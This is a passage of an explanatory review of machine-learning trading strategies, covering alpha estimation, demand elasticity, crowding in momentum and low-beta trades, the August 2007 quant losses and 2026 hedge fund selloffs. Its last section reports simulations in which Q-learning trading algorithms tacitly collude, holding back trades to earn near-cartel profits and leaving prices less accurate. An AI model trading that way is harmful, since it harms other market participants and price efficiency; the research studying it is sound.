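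Among the 12,734 stocks with at least five years of data, the estimated alpha was more than two standard errors from zero for 7.6% and more than three for 1.1%. Normally distributed noise alone would give about 4.6% and 0.3%. There seem to be more large estimates than chance would produce, but chance probably still accounts for most of the 7.6%.

They then simulated four strategies from 1970 onwards. Each month, each strategy estimated alphas from the previous 60 months and chose a portfolio for the next month. One strategy used the raw estimates, and another used the corrected estimates that are best in theory. A third traded only stocks that passed a significance test designed to keep false discoveries to about 5%. The fourth used the lasso, a common machine-learning method that here shrinks every estimate toward zero by a fixed amount and drops any that reach zero.

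Because traders also have information other than a stock's own past returns, Da and colleagues repeated the exercise on 1,322 portfolios, most of which group stocks by a characteristic that researchers had linked to returns. The alpha of such a portfolio measures how well the characteristic predicts returns after accounting for common risks. The table shows the yearly Sharpe ratios.

| Method | Individual stocks | Portfolios | Portfolios, only after publication of the characteristic |
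|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimates | 0.82 | 1.71 | 0.61 |
| Raw estimates | 0.70 | 1.67 | 0.66 |
| Significant alphas only | 0.65 | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.45 |
| Perfect knowledge (estimated) | 4.8 on average | above 20 | 5 to 20 |

The third column is the fairest test of what a trader could have earned, because nobody in 1975 knew which characteristics researchers would discover by 2015. The fall from 1.71 to 0.61 could mean that some discoveries were flukes, or that traders competed the profits away after reading about them.

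The strategy that required statistical significance held no stocks in 284 of the 612 months and an average of six in the others. The raw and corrected strategies held about 2,800. Thousands of bets that are individually too weak to pass a significance test can still be worth making together, so a method that avoids false discoveries can still earn poor returns.

These results are good evidence that the achievable Sharpe ratio is modest. The claim that a lot of alpha remains hidden depends on the perfect-knowledge figure, which is less certain. Da and colleagues estimate it by dividing each stock's squared estimated alpha by its estimated variance, adding up the results, and subtracting N/T, the number of stocks divided by the number of months, to correct for noise. This method can detect that alphas exist without identifying which stocks have them. But with about 2,800 stocks and 60 months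 of data, N/T is 47, while a Sharpe ratio of 4.8 a year corresponds to a remainder of only 1.9.

That is a small difference between two large numbers. Variances estimated from 60 months are also imprecise, which raises the expected noise term by about 5%, or roughly 2.5. By this rough calculation, the method would give a ratio of about 5.5 in a market with normally distributed noise and no alpha. A ratio of 0.82 over 51 years is hard to attribute to luck, so there was some alpha to find. The amount of additional alpha in individual stocks is much less certain than the gap between 0.82 and 4.8 suggests.

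The timing of the profits is also hard to explain by statistical noise alone. The strategies for individual stocks earned most of their money between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, and little after 2005, so noise would have to have become a much bigger problem.

### Elasticity from portfolio weights

After choosing its stocks, a fund must still decide how to respond when their prices move. If other investors sell a stock for reasons unrelated to its business, the price falls below the stock's value, and a trader who buys heavily will push it back up. Davis measured how strongly learning strategies would counter such price drops.

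A fund with capital K that puts a fraction w of it into a stock priced at p holds s = Kw/p shares. A 1% move in one stock hardly changes the capital of a diversified fund, so K can stay fixed, and the elasticity is

η = 1 − (1/w) × (change in w per unit change in log p)

The formula gives 1 for a fund that keeps the same weight at any price, and 0 for an index fund, whose weight rises in proportion to the price. For the value fund in the first section, the stock's score is 0.30 and falls by 0.37 per unit of log price, so the formula gives 1 + 0.37/0.30, or 2.2.

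### The textbook trader

To see how strongly a textbook investor would react, Davis starts from the standard rule for choosing a portfolio,

w = m / (gσ²)

Here m is the expected return of the stock beyond that of the mix of other stocks that best matches its risk. σ² is the variance of the part of its return that the mix doesn't match, and g measures how much the investor dislikes risk. When the price falls, m rises and the investor buys. The elasticity is

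η = 1 + (1/w) × (rise in m per unit fall in log p) / (gσ²)

Davis estimates each part from US data. A 1% price fall adds 0.048 percentage points to the next month's expected return, with a standard error of 0.008. The unmatched part of a stock's return has a standard deviation of 17.2% a month. For an investor who holds the market portfolio without borrowing, g is about 6.08. Then gσ² is 6.08 × 0.172² = 0.18, and

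η ≈ 1 + 0.048/(0.18w) ≈ 1 + 0.27/w

The average month in the sample had 3,481 stocks. A stock with a weight of 1/3,481 has an elasticity of about 930, and the average over all stocks, weighted by market value, is 929. The largest stock has an elasticity of about 11, and some of the smallest are above a million. The choice of g doesn't affect these elasticities, because an investor who takes more risk holds more of every stock and the percentage response stays the same. Other calibrations give higher figures, such as the 6,000 that Davis cites from Antti Petajisto.

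The response seems less absurd as a share of total capital. After a 1% price fall, the investor wants to add 0.27% of total capital to the stock. That is nine times the initial holding because the holding was only 0.03% of capital.

Since w = m/(gσ²), the elasticity can also be written without the weight, as 1 + 0.048/m. In the textbook case m is only about 0.005% a month, because other stocks are almost perfect substitutes for any given one. An investor who expects a stock to beat its substitutes by 1% a month holds much more of it from the start, and has an elasticity of only 1 + 0.048/0.01 = 5.8. *Why is Asset Demand Inelastic?* (Davis, Kargar and Li, 2023) analyzes elasticity this way and finds that both parts of the fraction lower it, because prices forecast returns weakly and stocks have expected returns that other stocks don't replicate. A high alpha can thus make an investor less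 responsive to price in percentage terms.

### Thirteen published strategies

Davis then measured the elasticities of the thirteen strategies described in the first section. For each stock and month, he calculated how a small price change would alter the predictors that contain the price, and how those changes would alter the stock's weight.

The elasticities are hard to average because the formula divides by w, so tiny holdings can produce extreme values. If a strategy with 0.001% of its capital in a large company doubles that holding after a 1% price fall, its elasticity is 100 even though the trade is tiny. Davis's main averages weight stocks by market value and are *winsorised*, meaning that values below the 5th percentile or above the 95th are replaced by the values at those percentiles. The table compares them with two averages that keep the extreme values.

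| Strategy | By market value, winsorised | By market value, extremes kept | By size of position, extremes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, a type of neural network | 9.4 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Linear rule with shrinkage (Kozak, Nagel and Santosh) | 3.3 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| Davis's neural network | 2.2 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear rule (Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov) | 1.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Decision trees (Bryzgalova, Pelger and Zhu) | 0.1 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
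| Four-factor model (Hou, Xue and Zhang) | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all thirteen | 2.6 | 18.1 | 2.9 |

When the average weights stocks by market value, it is seven times as high without winsorising. The last column, which weights by position size, is a more useful check. A stock's total elasticity is roughly the average of its holders' elasticities, weighted by how much each holds, so tiny positions should count for little. This weighting gives an average of 2.9 even with the extreme values kept. All these figures cover only stocks that the strategies buy; including short positions raises the main average from 2.6 to 2.9. Even the highest figure in the table, 77, is a twelfth of the textbook value.

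A few of the elasticity measures are negative, which means that the strategy buys more shares when the price rises, as a momentum trader would. For the decision-tree strategy, the average weighted by position size becomes −1.2 when winsorised.

Some of the measured elasticities are near zero partly because of how elasticity is measured. Many strategies sort stocks into groups and treat every stock in a group alike. A 1% price change usually leaves a stock in the same group, so the measured response is small or zero, although the strategy may trade heavily when the stock crosses a boundary. When Davis gave six of the strategies weights proportional to market value and made the boundaries sharper, their average elasticity fell from 1.7 to almost zero. The calculation also omits the slower response from refitting a rule on new data.

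### Why the strategies react so little

Common risks in the strategies' portfolios, such as exposure to cheap stocks as a group, don't explain the weak response. Davis used each strategy in turn to hedge each of the others, and the 156 hedged portfolios had an average elasticity of 2.1, compared with 2.6 before hedging. Many of them still earned a substantial alpha, so a lack of alpha doesn't explain the weak response either.

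Davis attributes this to low prices being an unreliable sign of high returns. The extra 0.048 points of expected return are tiny compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 17.2 points. The profit from buying cheap stocks has also varied greatly between periods. A strategy fitted to such a record spreads its money over many cheap stocks without betting heavily on any one.

A rough calculation shows why a real fund could hardly do otherwise. The textbook investor starts with a sensible portfolio and reacts to one small price change, but stocks already differ greatly in how expensive they are. Suppose the typical stock is 30% cheaper or more expensive than its accounts suggest. A fund that applied the textbook response to those differences as well would take a long or short position worth 30 × 0.27%, or about 8% of its capital, in each of 3,481 stocks. Its positions would total about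 280 times its capital.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation. When the data on all stocks are combined, the estimated effect of a price fall is six standard errors from zero, so the average relation isn't in much doubt. It is harder for a strategy to learn how reliable that relation is for a particular stock, or in the next decade. The design of the strategies also matters, because most of the predictors don't use the current price, and not all of the others favor stocks that have become cheaper. In Davis's data, a strategy that buys last month's losers responds strongly to a price fall, and the autoencoder's high elasticity comes largely from such trades.

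Another result suggests that real funds may respond even less to price changes. When the prices of many related stocks move together, the strategies mostly have elasticities between −1 and 1. They score each stock relative to others, so if all cheap stocks fall by 5%, their ranking hardly changes. The strategies would therefore do little to correct a mispricing shared by a whole group of stocks.

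Trading costs have an even larger effect. When Davis assumed that a fund moves only 3% of the way towards its target portfolio each month, which he calls deliberately cautious, the average elasticity fell to 0.03. A fund with lower costs would move faster, but any fund that trades gradually will respond less in the short run than the table suggests.

### Low elasticity and standing positions

Strategies with such low elasticities may still remove much alpha. Elasticity describes how a fund's holdings change after a price change, but the holdings themselves also affect prices, even if the fund never reacts to price changes.

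Suppose learning strategies take over 10% of all the money in the market from investors who held index-like portfolios. They want three times the index weight in a certain stock, so at the old price they would hold 30% of its shares. The other investors want the remaining 90%, and have an elasticity of 1. Total demand is 120% of the shares that exist, so the price has to rise by about

20 / (30η + 90)

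where η is the elasticity of the strategies. If outsiders later sell 10% of the shares for no good reason, the price falls by about 10/(30η + 90). Without the learning strategies it would fall by 10%.

| Elasticity of the strategies | Price rise when they enter | Price fall when outsiders later sell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 11% |
| 2.6 | 12% | 6% |
| 930 | 0.07% | 0.04% |

The strategies would cancel almost all of the later fall if their elasticity were 930, but at 2.6 they cancel less than half of it, even though they are heavily invested in this stock. A stock in which they hold only 10% of the shares would still fall by 8.6%. These figures support Davis's claim that money managed by these strategies does little to protect an ordinary stock from new price shocks.

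If the stock was initially 12% underpriced, however, strategies with an elasticity of 2.6 remove the whole mispricing by taking up their positions. Low elasticity makes this effect larger because the strategies keep buying as the price rises.

Whether alpha survives therefore also depends on whether the strategies choose the right stocks. Davis found that alpha largely persisted in a simulated market containing these strategies, which he attributes partly to their low elasticity and partly to their failure to separate alpha from common risk. If alphas are as weak and rare as Da and colleagues believe, many of the stocks a strategy favors will be fairly priced or only slightly cheap. The same purchases would leave a stock that was 4% too cheap about 8% too expensive, and a strategy with an elasticity of 2.6 would keep most of its shares.

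## The view that shared trading can enlarge mispricing before it reverses

Machine-learning strategies can push a stock's price above its fair value by buying a stock that is already fairly priced, or by buying an underpriced one when too many of them do so at once. Some economists therefore expect shared trading to enlarge mispricing for a while. Early buyers then earn high returns, and later buyers lose money when prices fall back.

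### Traders who can't see the crowd

The economist Jeremy Stein pointed out in 2009 that a trader who finds a profitable rule doesn't know how much money already follows it, and that some rules don't show when the price has moved far enough.

Suppose good news makes a company's shares worth 10% more. Most investors react slowly, so the price at first rises by only 4%. Momentum traders know from past data that such rises tend to continue, and each buys enough to raise the price by another 0.5%. Value traders estimate what the shares are worth, and each buys enough to close a quarter of the remaining gap between the price and that estimate. The table shows where the price ends up if only one of the two types trades.

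| Number of traders | Price with momentum traders | Price with value traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% too low | 6% too low |
| 12 | correct | 1.5% too low |
| 24 | 6% too high | 0.9% too low |
| 36 | 12% too high | 0.6% too low |

Value traders buy less as the price approaches their estimate of the value, so they don't need to know how many others are making the same trade. If their estimate is right, they never push the price past the value. A larger crowd of momentum traders, however, pushes the price up more, and each of them sees the larger rise as a stronger reason to buy.

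*The Booms and Busts of Beta Arbitrage* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a trade in which traders can see when to stop. Some foreign companies' shares trade both at home and, through certificates, in the United States. Anyone can compare the two prices, and traders close most gaps within minutes. If more traders than usual join the trade, the gap narrows and the others stop trading on it.

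Momentum traders can learn from experience how large the crowd usually is, and adjust their orders. In the example they would expect 12 traders, and the price would be right on average. Their trading would leave the price further from its value than before only if more than 24 took part. The argument therefore holds only if the amount of money in a strategy varies a lot, in ways that traders fail to allow for. In *Comomentum*, Lou and Polk (2022) model momentum traders who push prices too far even when they know how much money follows the strategy. They trade less when the crowd is large, but not by enough to offset its size.

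Most learning strategies fall somewhere between the two rules, because most of the predictors Davis used don't include the share price. A fund that buys companies for their profitability can't tell from that measure whether other funds have already bid up the shares, so it would still own them when they trade well above fair value.

### Buying ahead of trend followers

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, argued that traders may push a price past its value even when they know that value, because they can profit from doing so if other investors buy whenever prices have risen.

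A simplified version has three groups of traders. In January, a few speculators learn that a stock is worth 10% more than its price. A second group learns this in February. The third group, trend followers, ignores the news and looks only at past prices. For every 1% that the stock rose in January, their purchases in February raise its price another 0.5%.

Without the speculators, nothing happens in January. The trend followers have no trend to follow, and in February the price rises by the correct 10%. With the speculators, the price rises in January. If it rose by 10%, the trend followers would take it to 15% in February, so it would still be worth buying. The speculators compete with one another until they pay as much in January as they can sell for in February. If p is the rise in the price, then

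p = 10 + 0.5p

and p is 20%. In February the speculators sell to the trend followers at this price, and later it falls back to 10%. The best-informed traders in the market have caused the whole overshoot.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the trend followers react. If they added 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the price would rise by only 11.1%. The timing of news matters too. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds more trading dates and a second piece of news to the model. Prices can then react too much or too little, or even move in the wrong direction, and speculation can be stabilising.

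A machine-learning strategy could take either role. It follows trends if momentum is one of its predictors. It could also find in past data that certain price rises attract buyers a month later, and buy ahead of those buyers without its owners knowing why the pattern exists.

### How new money improves a strategy's record

When a fund receives new money, it usually buys more of what it already owns. Lou and Polk cite two studies of mutual funds that found this and also found that such purchases make the stocks the funds have in common move together.

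Suppose the market's demand elasticity is 0.8, which is within the range of published estimates. A group of funds owns 5% of the shares of certain companies and receives enough new money to buy another 1%. The purchases raise the price by 1%/0.8, or 1.25%. The shares the funds already owned also gain 1.25%, and in the funds' record this gain looks the same as one from good forecasts.

The better record attracts more money. Say investors respond to each extra 1% of return by adding 2% to the funds' assets. The 1.25% gain then brings in 2.5%, which buys another 0.125% of the shares and raises the price by about 0.16%. This attracts a little more money, and so on. The size of each round relative to the one before is

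k × s / η

where k is how strongly money follows returns (here 2), s is the fraction of the shares that the funds own, and η is the elasticity. In this case the ratio is one-eighth, and the rounds add up to a price rise of 1.43%. If the funds owned 20% of the shares, the ratio would be a half and the same initial purchase would raise the price by 2.5%. At 40% each round would be as large as the last. The price would keep rising until investors ran out of money or became more willing to sell. So a loop that hardly matters for a small group of funds could matter a great deal for a large one.

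None of this changes what the companies earn. A buyer who pays 2.5% more for the same future profits should expect a lower return, even as the strategy's record improves. The investors in Berk and Green's model would allow for this because they know how a fund's size affects its returns, but investors who look only at the record can't.

Returns raised by inflows also enter the data that funds use to refit their models. Suppose a predictor's true return is 2% a year. For the last two years, inflows bought 2% of the relevant shares each year, which added 2.5 points to the annual return. A fund that refits its model on ten years of data now estimates a return of 2.5%. If its positions are proportional to its forecasts, it increases them by a quarter. A fund using only three years of data estimates 3.7% and increases its positions by more than 80%. The extra return lasts only while the funds'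 holdings keep growing, but the ten-year average can stay too high for years after that.

This is a case of *performative prediction*, in which forecasts change what they forecast. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, credit Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with working out the idea for machine learning. Meng and Chen expect trading to change the data in the opposite way from the example. In their model, AI funds that find the same pattern trade it away, and a fund that retrains on the resulting prices finds a weaker signal. When 70% of institutions use AI, a typical signal in the model loses half its strength in 18 months, compared with about five years before AI. These figures follow largely from the values Meng and Chen assumed, and the model was tested on simulated portfolios and fund returns. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its strength.

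Crowding can raise or lower a signal's measured return, and which effect dominates depends on timing. Funds that buy before the month over which a researcher measures the return use up part of it, while funds still buying during that month add to it. Crowding could therefore make a signal look better than it is at first and worse later. Mispricing grows in some simulations of markets with learning strategies, but researchers need a way to measure crowding to find out whether it also grows in real markets.

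### Crowded momentum

Nobody has a full list of the traders who follow a strategy, and many of them borrow or sell short without having to report it. Lou and Polk therefore looked for the effect of this trading on prices. If many traders buy the same group of stocks at the same time, those stocks should rise together for no other apparent reason.

At the end of each month, Lou and Polk ranked US stocks by their return over the past year, leaving out the most recent month. They took the top tenth (the winners) and the bottom tenth (the losers), and removed the part of each stock's weekly returns that its industry, the market, company size or cheapness could explain. They then calculated how closely each stock's remaining returns followed those of the rest of its group over the year. Their measure, which they call *comomentum*, is

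½ × (average correlation among winners + average correlation among losers)

The measure averaged 0.092 from 1965 on and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. It tended to be high after momentum had done well, when institutions owned more of the winning stocks, and when hedge funds had more money, as one would expect if it measures crowding.

Lou and Polk then divided the months into five groups by comomentum and tracked a portfolio that bought the winners and sold the losers. The table shows the portfolio's average monthly return.

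| Period | Least crowded months | Most crowded months |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the purchase | 8.50% | 11.09% |
| First year after | 0.88% | −0.18% |
| Second year after | 0.24% | −0.84% |
| Third and fourth years after | 0.08% | 0.07% |

The first row describes how Lou and Polk picked the stocks, not a profit anyone could have earned by following the rule. After that, the portfolio did well if few others seemed to hold it and badly if many did. It returned 12.7% less in the most crowded periods than in the least crowded ones in the first year, and another 13% less in the second. By the end of the fourth year, the total gap between winners and losers, counted from the start of the ranking year, was about the same in both kinds of period. This suggests the underlying news was similar and the extra rise in crowded periods was an overshoot.

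In the three months after the purchase, the portfolio also lost more than 1% on a larger share of days in crowded periods (22.5%) than in uncrowded periods (8.4%).

Stocks can also move together because of shared news or a shared risk that Lou and Polk failed to remove, but they offer evidence against this explanation of their result. Before 1965, when institutions owned little of the stock market, comomentum didn't predict momentum returns. In later data, the reversal was much stronger among stocks that institutions owned heavily. How closely the same stocks moved together a year earlier, before they became winners and losers, predicted nothing. The two-year returns overlap, so the 564 months in the sample contain far fewer separate episodes, but the result holds without the technology bubble or the crash of 2008–2009. Lou and Polk accept that some future theory of risk could still explain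 it.

The table gives the results of the same exercise for other strategies. It shows how much more or less each earned per month over the following two years if it had been crowded.

| Strategy | Effect of buying on the signal | Most crowded minus least crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | strengthens it | −1.07% |
| Earnings momentum (buy after good earnings news) | little direct effect | −0.04% |
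| Value | weakens it | +1.17% |
| Long-term reversal (buy the losers of past years) | weakens it | +1.22% |

Lou and Polk attribute the positive figures to value traders being most active when stocks are unusually cheap, and to their buying closing only part of the gap. In earnings momentum, crowding did no visible harm, even though earnings news contains no price and so gives traders no obvious point at which to stop. This matters for machine-learning strategies because it suggests that the danger comes mainly from rules whose own trades strengthen the signal, rather than from every rule that ignores the price.

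More capital may also not mean more crowding in this sense. Comomentum rose only slightly over the decades when professional money in such strategies grew enormously. Lou and Polk think markets became easier to trade in, so each dollar moved prices less.

Lou and Polk got similar results when they judged crowding only against the previous ten or twenty years, so a trader could have predicted the reversal at the time. A learning strategy could therefore use comomentum as another predictor and leave crowded trades early. But it might also stay in for a while, because the most crowded portfolios in a faster version of momentum, based on six months of returns, had an alpha of 2.21% in the following month. Traders who could get out in time had a reason to join the crowd, much as in De Long and colleagues' model.

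### Crowded low-risk stocks

Huang and colleagues, including Lou and Polk, found a similar pattern in a strategy that doesn't resemble trend following. Low-β stocks have tended to return more than their risk warrants and high-β stocks less, so professional investors buy low-β stocks and sell high-β ones. They measured crowding by how closely the low-β stocks moved together after accounting for the market, company size and valuation.

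The strategy's profits took up to three years to arrive when it was uncrowded, but when it was crowded, it did well in the first six months and badly in the third year. Its third-year alpha, measured against six factors including momentum, was 1.50% a month lower after crowded periods than after uncrowded ones.

The feedback here comes from the companies' own debts. A company's shares are riskier if it has a lot of debt compared with the value of its equity. If the debt itself is safe, then

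β of the shares = β of the business × (1 + debt/equity)

For example, two companies might each have $100 million of debt and $100 million of equity. The first has a business β of 0.4 and a share β of 0.8, and the second has a business β of 0.8 and a share β of 1.6. If funds buy the first company's shares until they rise by 10% and sell the second's until they fall by 10%, the share βs become 0.76 and 1.69. The first stock now looks even safer and the second even riskier, although neither business has changed. A fund that picks stocks by β therefore has more reason to hold these positions after the trade.

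Huang and colleagues found that the gap in β widened when the strategy was crowded, especially among companies with more debt. The later reversals were also stronger among these companies. A model that uses dozens of predictors may contain similar feedback loops, and its users may not notice them.

The reversals occurred mainly in large, liquid stocks with little company-specific risk. Avramov and colleagues found that the profits of deep-learning strategies came largely from small, illiquid stocks with high company-specific risk. Large funds can't put much money into such stocks, so they may crowd into the large, liquid ones, where the profits are smaller.

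The two studies share authors and a method, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. They are good evidence that a shared strategy can push prices too far, but they tested simple, well-known rules rather than machine-learning strategies.

### Leverage and forced selling

The reversals that Lou, Polk and their colleagues found took years. Prices can reverse much faster if the funds have borrowed.

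Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, explain why statistical arbitrage funds tend to borrow more as their strategies become less profitable. They simulated a strategy that each day buys the US stocks that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. Before costs, it earned 0.57% a day in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. In 1998, a fund could have earned that year's return by buying $1 of shares and shorting $1 for each dollar of capital. To earn the same return in 2006, it would have needed almost $4 of each, which Khandani and Lo call a leverage of 8:1. So when competing capital reduces excess returns, funds can end up with larger positions and less room for error.

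A fund with $100 million of capital and leverage of 8:1 has bought $400 million of shares and sold short another $400 million. If the shares it owns fall by 1.25% and those it sold short rise by 1.25%, it loses $10 million. It now has $90 million of capital and still has $800 million of positions. To get back to 8:1, as its lenders or its own risk rules may require, it must cut the positions to $720 million. The $10 million loss therefore leads to $80 million of trades, which push prices further against the fund because it sells shares it owns and buys back shares it sold short.

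If other funds hold the same positions, they lose money too. Say that together they own 5% of the shares on one side and are short 5% on the other, and that the elasticity is again 0.8. A loss of 10% of capital makes them cut their positions by 10%, or 0.5% of the shares. Prices move against them by 0.625%, which at 8:1 costs another 5% of capital. Each round is half the size of the last, and the first loss of 10% ends up at 20%. The ratio between rounds is

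L × s / η

where L is the leverage. This is the formula for new money with leverage in place of k. Since L is 8 here and k was 2, the loop is four times as strong on the way out as on the way in. With 10% of the shares instead of 5%, each round would be as large as the one before. The calculation assumes that every fund sells at once and none has spare capital, so it is a bad case, but over a few days buyers may also be scarcer than an elasticity of 0.8 implies.

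### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful statistical arbitrage funds suddenly lost large amounts of money while the stock market was fairly calm. Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' positions, so they used their own simulated strategy, with leverage of 8:1, to reconstruct what happened.

| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.01% | +2.42% |
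| Tuesday 7 August | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With daily returns compounded, a fund that kept the same leverage all week would have lost 5.5%, while one that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 15% because it would have missed half of Friday's recovery. Real funds did cut their positions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported losses of 8.7% so far that month at a Renaissance Technologies fund, 18% by 8 August at a Highbridge fund, and more than 30% in a week at a Goldman Sachs fund.

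Khandani and Lo tentatively suggest that somebody had to sell a large portfolio quickly. They suspect a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies, which had lost money on mortgages and other credit and sold its stocks to raise cash. In their account, the sales moved prices against everyone with similar positions and forced some of them to sell too. The evidence is indirect. Nothing else in the markets seemed to account for the losses on 7 and 8 August, and the rise in the S&P 500 makes it unlikely that ordinary stock funds were selling heavily. Friday's rebound also suggests that the selling itself, not news about the companies, caused the earlier price moves.

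Their second paper on the episode, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, uses records of about 805 million trades to trace the start to two bursts of selling, one between 10:45 and 11:30 am on 1 August and the other from the market's opening until 1 pm on 6 August. Portfolios of cheap stocks had already been losing money through July, which suggests that somebody had been selling for weeks. From 8 August, traders who normally buy from hurried sellers and resell later seem to have withdrawn. Such a withdrawal lowers η in the formula above. If η falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the ratio between rounds doubles, and losses that would have died out instead continue.

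A comparison with August 1998 supports the idea that capital and leverage made the difference. That month, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered the losses that led to its rescue, and other funds also had to sell bonds quickly, but the simulated stock strategy showed no clear sign of stress. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer funds then traded both bonds and stocks, and that such stock strategies managed less money and used less leverage. Two episodes are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

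August 2007 is weaker evidence that crowding had already made stocks too expensive. If it had, prices should have stayed down after the funds sold, but much of the move reversed within days. The forced selling seems to have created a new mispricing that anyone with cash on Thursday evening could profit from.

### The losses of 2026

On each of three days in 2026 (4 February, 28 July and 15 October), hedge funds that pick stocks by researching companies, funds that use systematic rules and funds that combine many strategies all fell by more than 0.8%. That hadn't happened on any day between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. The figures are from Goldman Sachs, which handles trades for many hedge funds, and appear in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), a summary of reports by Reuters and others.

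The October losses followed an unexpectedly high US inflation figure, which hurt companies that were borrowing and spending heavily on artificial intelligence. Hedge funds had been net buyers of a group of about 100 AI-related stocks since early 2025. From 8 to 14 October they were net sellers every day, mostly selling shares they owned rather than betting on further falls.

Funds that hedge against the market also lost money. An index of market-neutral stock funds from the research firm PivotalPath fell by 2.48% in October, while the S&P 500 fell by 0.87%. It was the index's worst October on record, according to preliminary data in Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. The magazine attributes the losses to crowded AI positions, a reversal in momentum and managers who cut their risk as prices fell.

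*Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October’s AI Selloff* (2026) reports that market-neutral funds in China that trade by statistical rules lost 3% to 5% in October. Money in the country's quantitative funds had more than doubled in under a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan. The losses after this growth fit the idea that rapid growth makes a strategy fragile, but one bad month can't establish it.

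These losses are evidence that many funds shared the same exposure, but not that machine learning caused it. Human stock pickers lost money on the same days as the systematic funds, and both had bet on AI companies, which anyone could do without using AI. The stock market also fell in October, whereas in August 2007 the damage was largely confined to quantitative funds during two days on which the market rose. Some firms known for quantitative trading also made money. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) lists gains of 0.7% for D. E. Shaw's Composite fund and 7.2% for Quantedge, along with losses of 3.4% at Balyasny and 2.3% at Millennium, which run many trading teams. Blaming machine learning would require knowing that funds using it held more of the same stocks than other funds did, and monthly returns don't show that.

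## The view that learning traders hold back and keep their profits

The traders in Da and colleagues' model leave mispricing in place because they can't tell which stocks are mispriced. Traders who know exactly what an asset is worth may also leave some mispricing in place, because they earn more that way. Competition normally limits this, as the Cournot example showed, but programs that learn to trade by trial and error may still hold back without any agreement to do so.

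### The gain from joint restraint

Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. They send their orders at the same time and pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Each buys | Mispricing left | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore their own effect on the price | 6,000 | none | nothing |
| Compete, allowing for that effect | 4,000 | $4 | $16,000 |
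| Act as a cartel (as if they were one trader) | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $4.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

A trader that cuts its trade from 6,000 to 4,000 shares is showing ordinary caution about its own price impact, and the cut raises its profit whatever the rival does. Cutting further to 3,000 raises its profit only if the rival does the same.

A trader who stops holding back earns an extra $2,250 once. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, the first trader loses $2,000 in every later period. The threat of that response is therefore enough to deter a trader who values a dollar of profit next period at more than about 53 cents today.

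Without such a threat, theory predicts fierce competition. In Kyle's model, a single informed trader trades gradually, so the price absorbs the information slowly. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several traders who have the same information and meet in a series of auctions. If one of them leaves a profit for the next auction, a rival can take it in this one, so they all trade aggressively and most of their information reaches the price very quickly. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, the price absorbs all of it immediately.

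Those traders compete over one piece of information, and once the price reflects it, they have no further profits to lose. Restraint is at least possible among funds that compete repeatedly over new assets, because they can lose future profits.

### Two algorithms in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market of this kind. In each period, traders buy and sell a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Two informed traders know exactly what it will pay. Dou and colleagues think of these two traders as funds whose researchers have already produced a forecast, perhaps by machine learning, so each fund's algorithm only has to decide how much to trade.

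The informed traders face noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who look only at the price, buying when it is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price to hold little of the asset and to keep the price close to the asset's value.

Each informed trader is a *reinforcement-learning* algorithm, which learns from the results of its own actions. The type in this experiment, Q-learning, keeps a table of scores. Each row is a situation, described by the last asset's price and value and the current asset's value. Each column is one of 15 order sizes. In every period, the algorithm goes through four steps:

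1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually picks the order with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random.
3. It sends the order and observes the profit.
4. It updates the score of that one order and leaves the others alone.

The update is

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The last term counts what happens after an order, including any reaction by the rival, as a result of that order, although the algorithm has no information that a rival exists. The algorithm places random orders less often over time. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate markets for each experiment and let each run until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods.

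### Higher profits and less accurate prices

Dou and colleagues measure restraint by

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

This measure is 0 if the traders compete and 1 if they earn as much as a cartel would. Traders who hold back only to limit their own price impact score 0, because competing traders already do this.

In the main experiment with little noise trading, the average score was about 0.75. Each algorithm earned about 54 per period, while the model implies about 49 under competition and 55 in a cartel. So a score of 0.75 means only about 10% more profit than under competition.

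Holding back affects prices more than profits. In a market like the one in the example, two traders who hold back enough to score 0.75 leave about 42% of the mispricing, compared with 33% if they compete. Mispricing is therefore a quarter higher, while profit is about a tenth higher. In the simulations, too, prices were less accurate and reflected less information when the algorithms earned more. Liquidity, which Dou and colleagues measure by how much of a random order the market maker has to absorb, was also lower.

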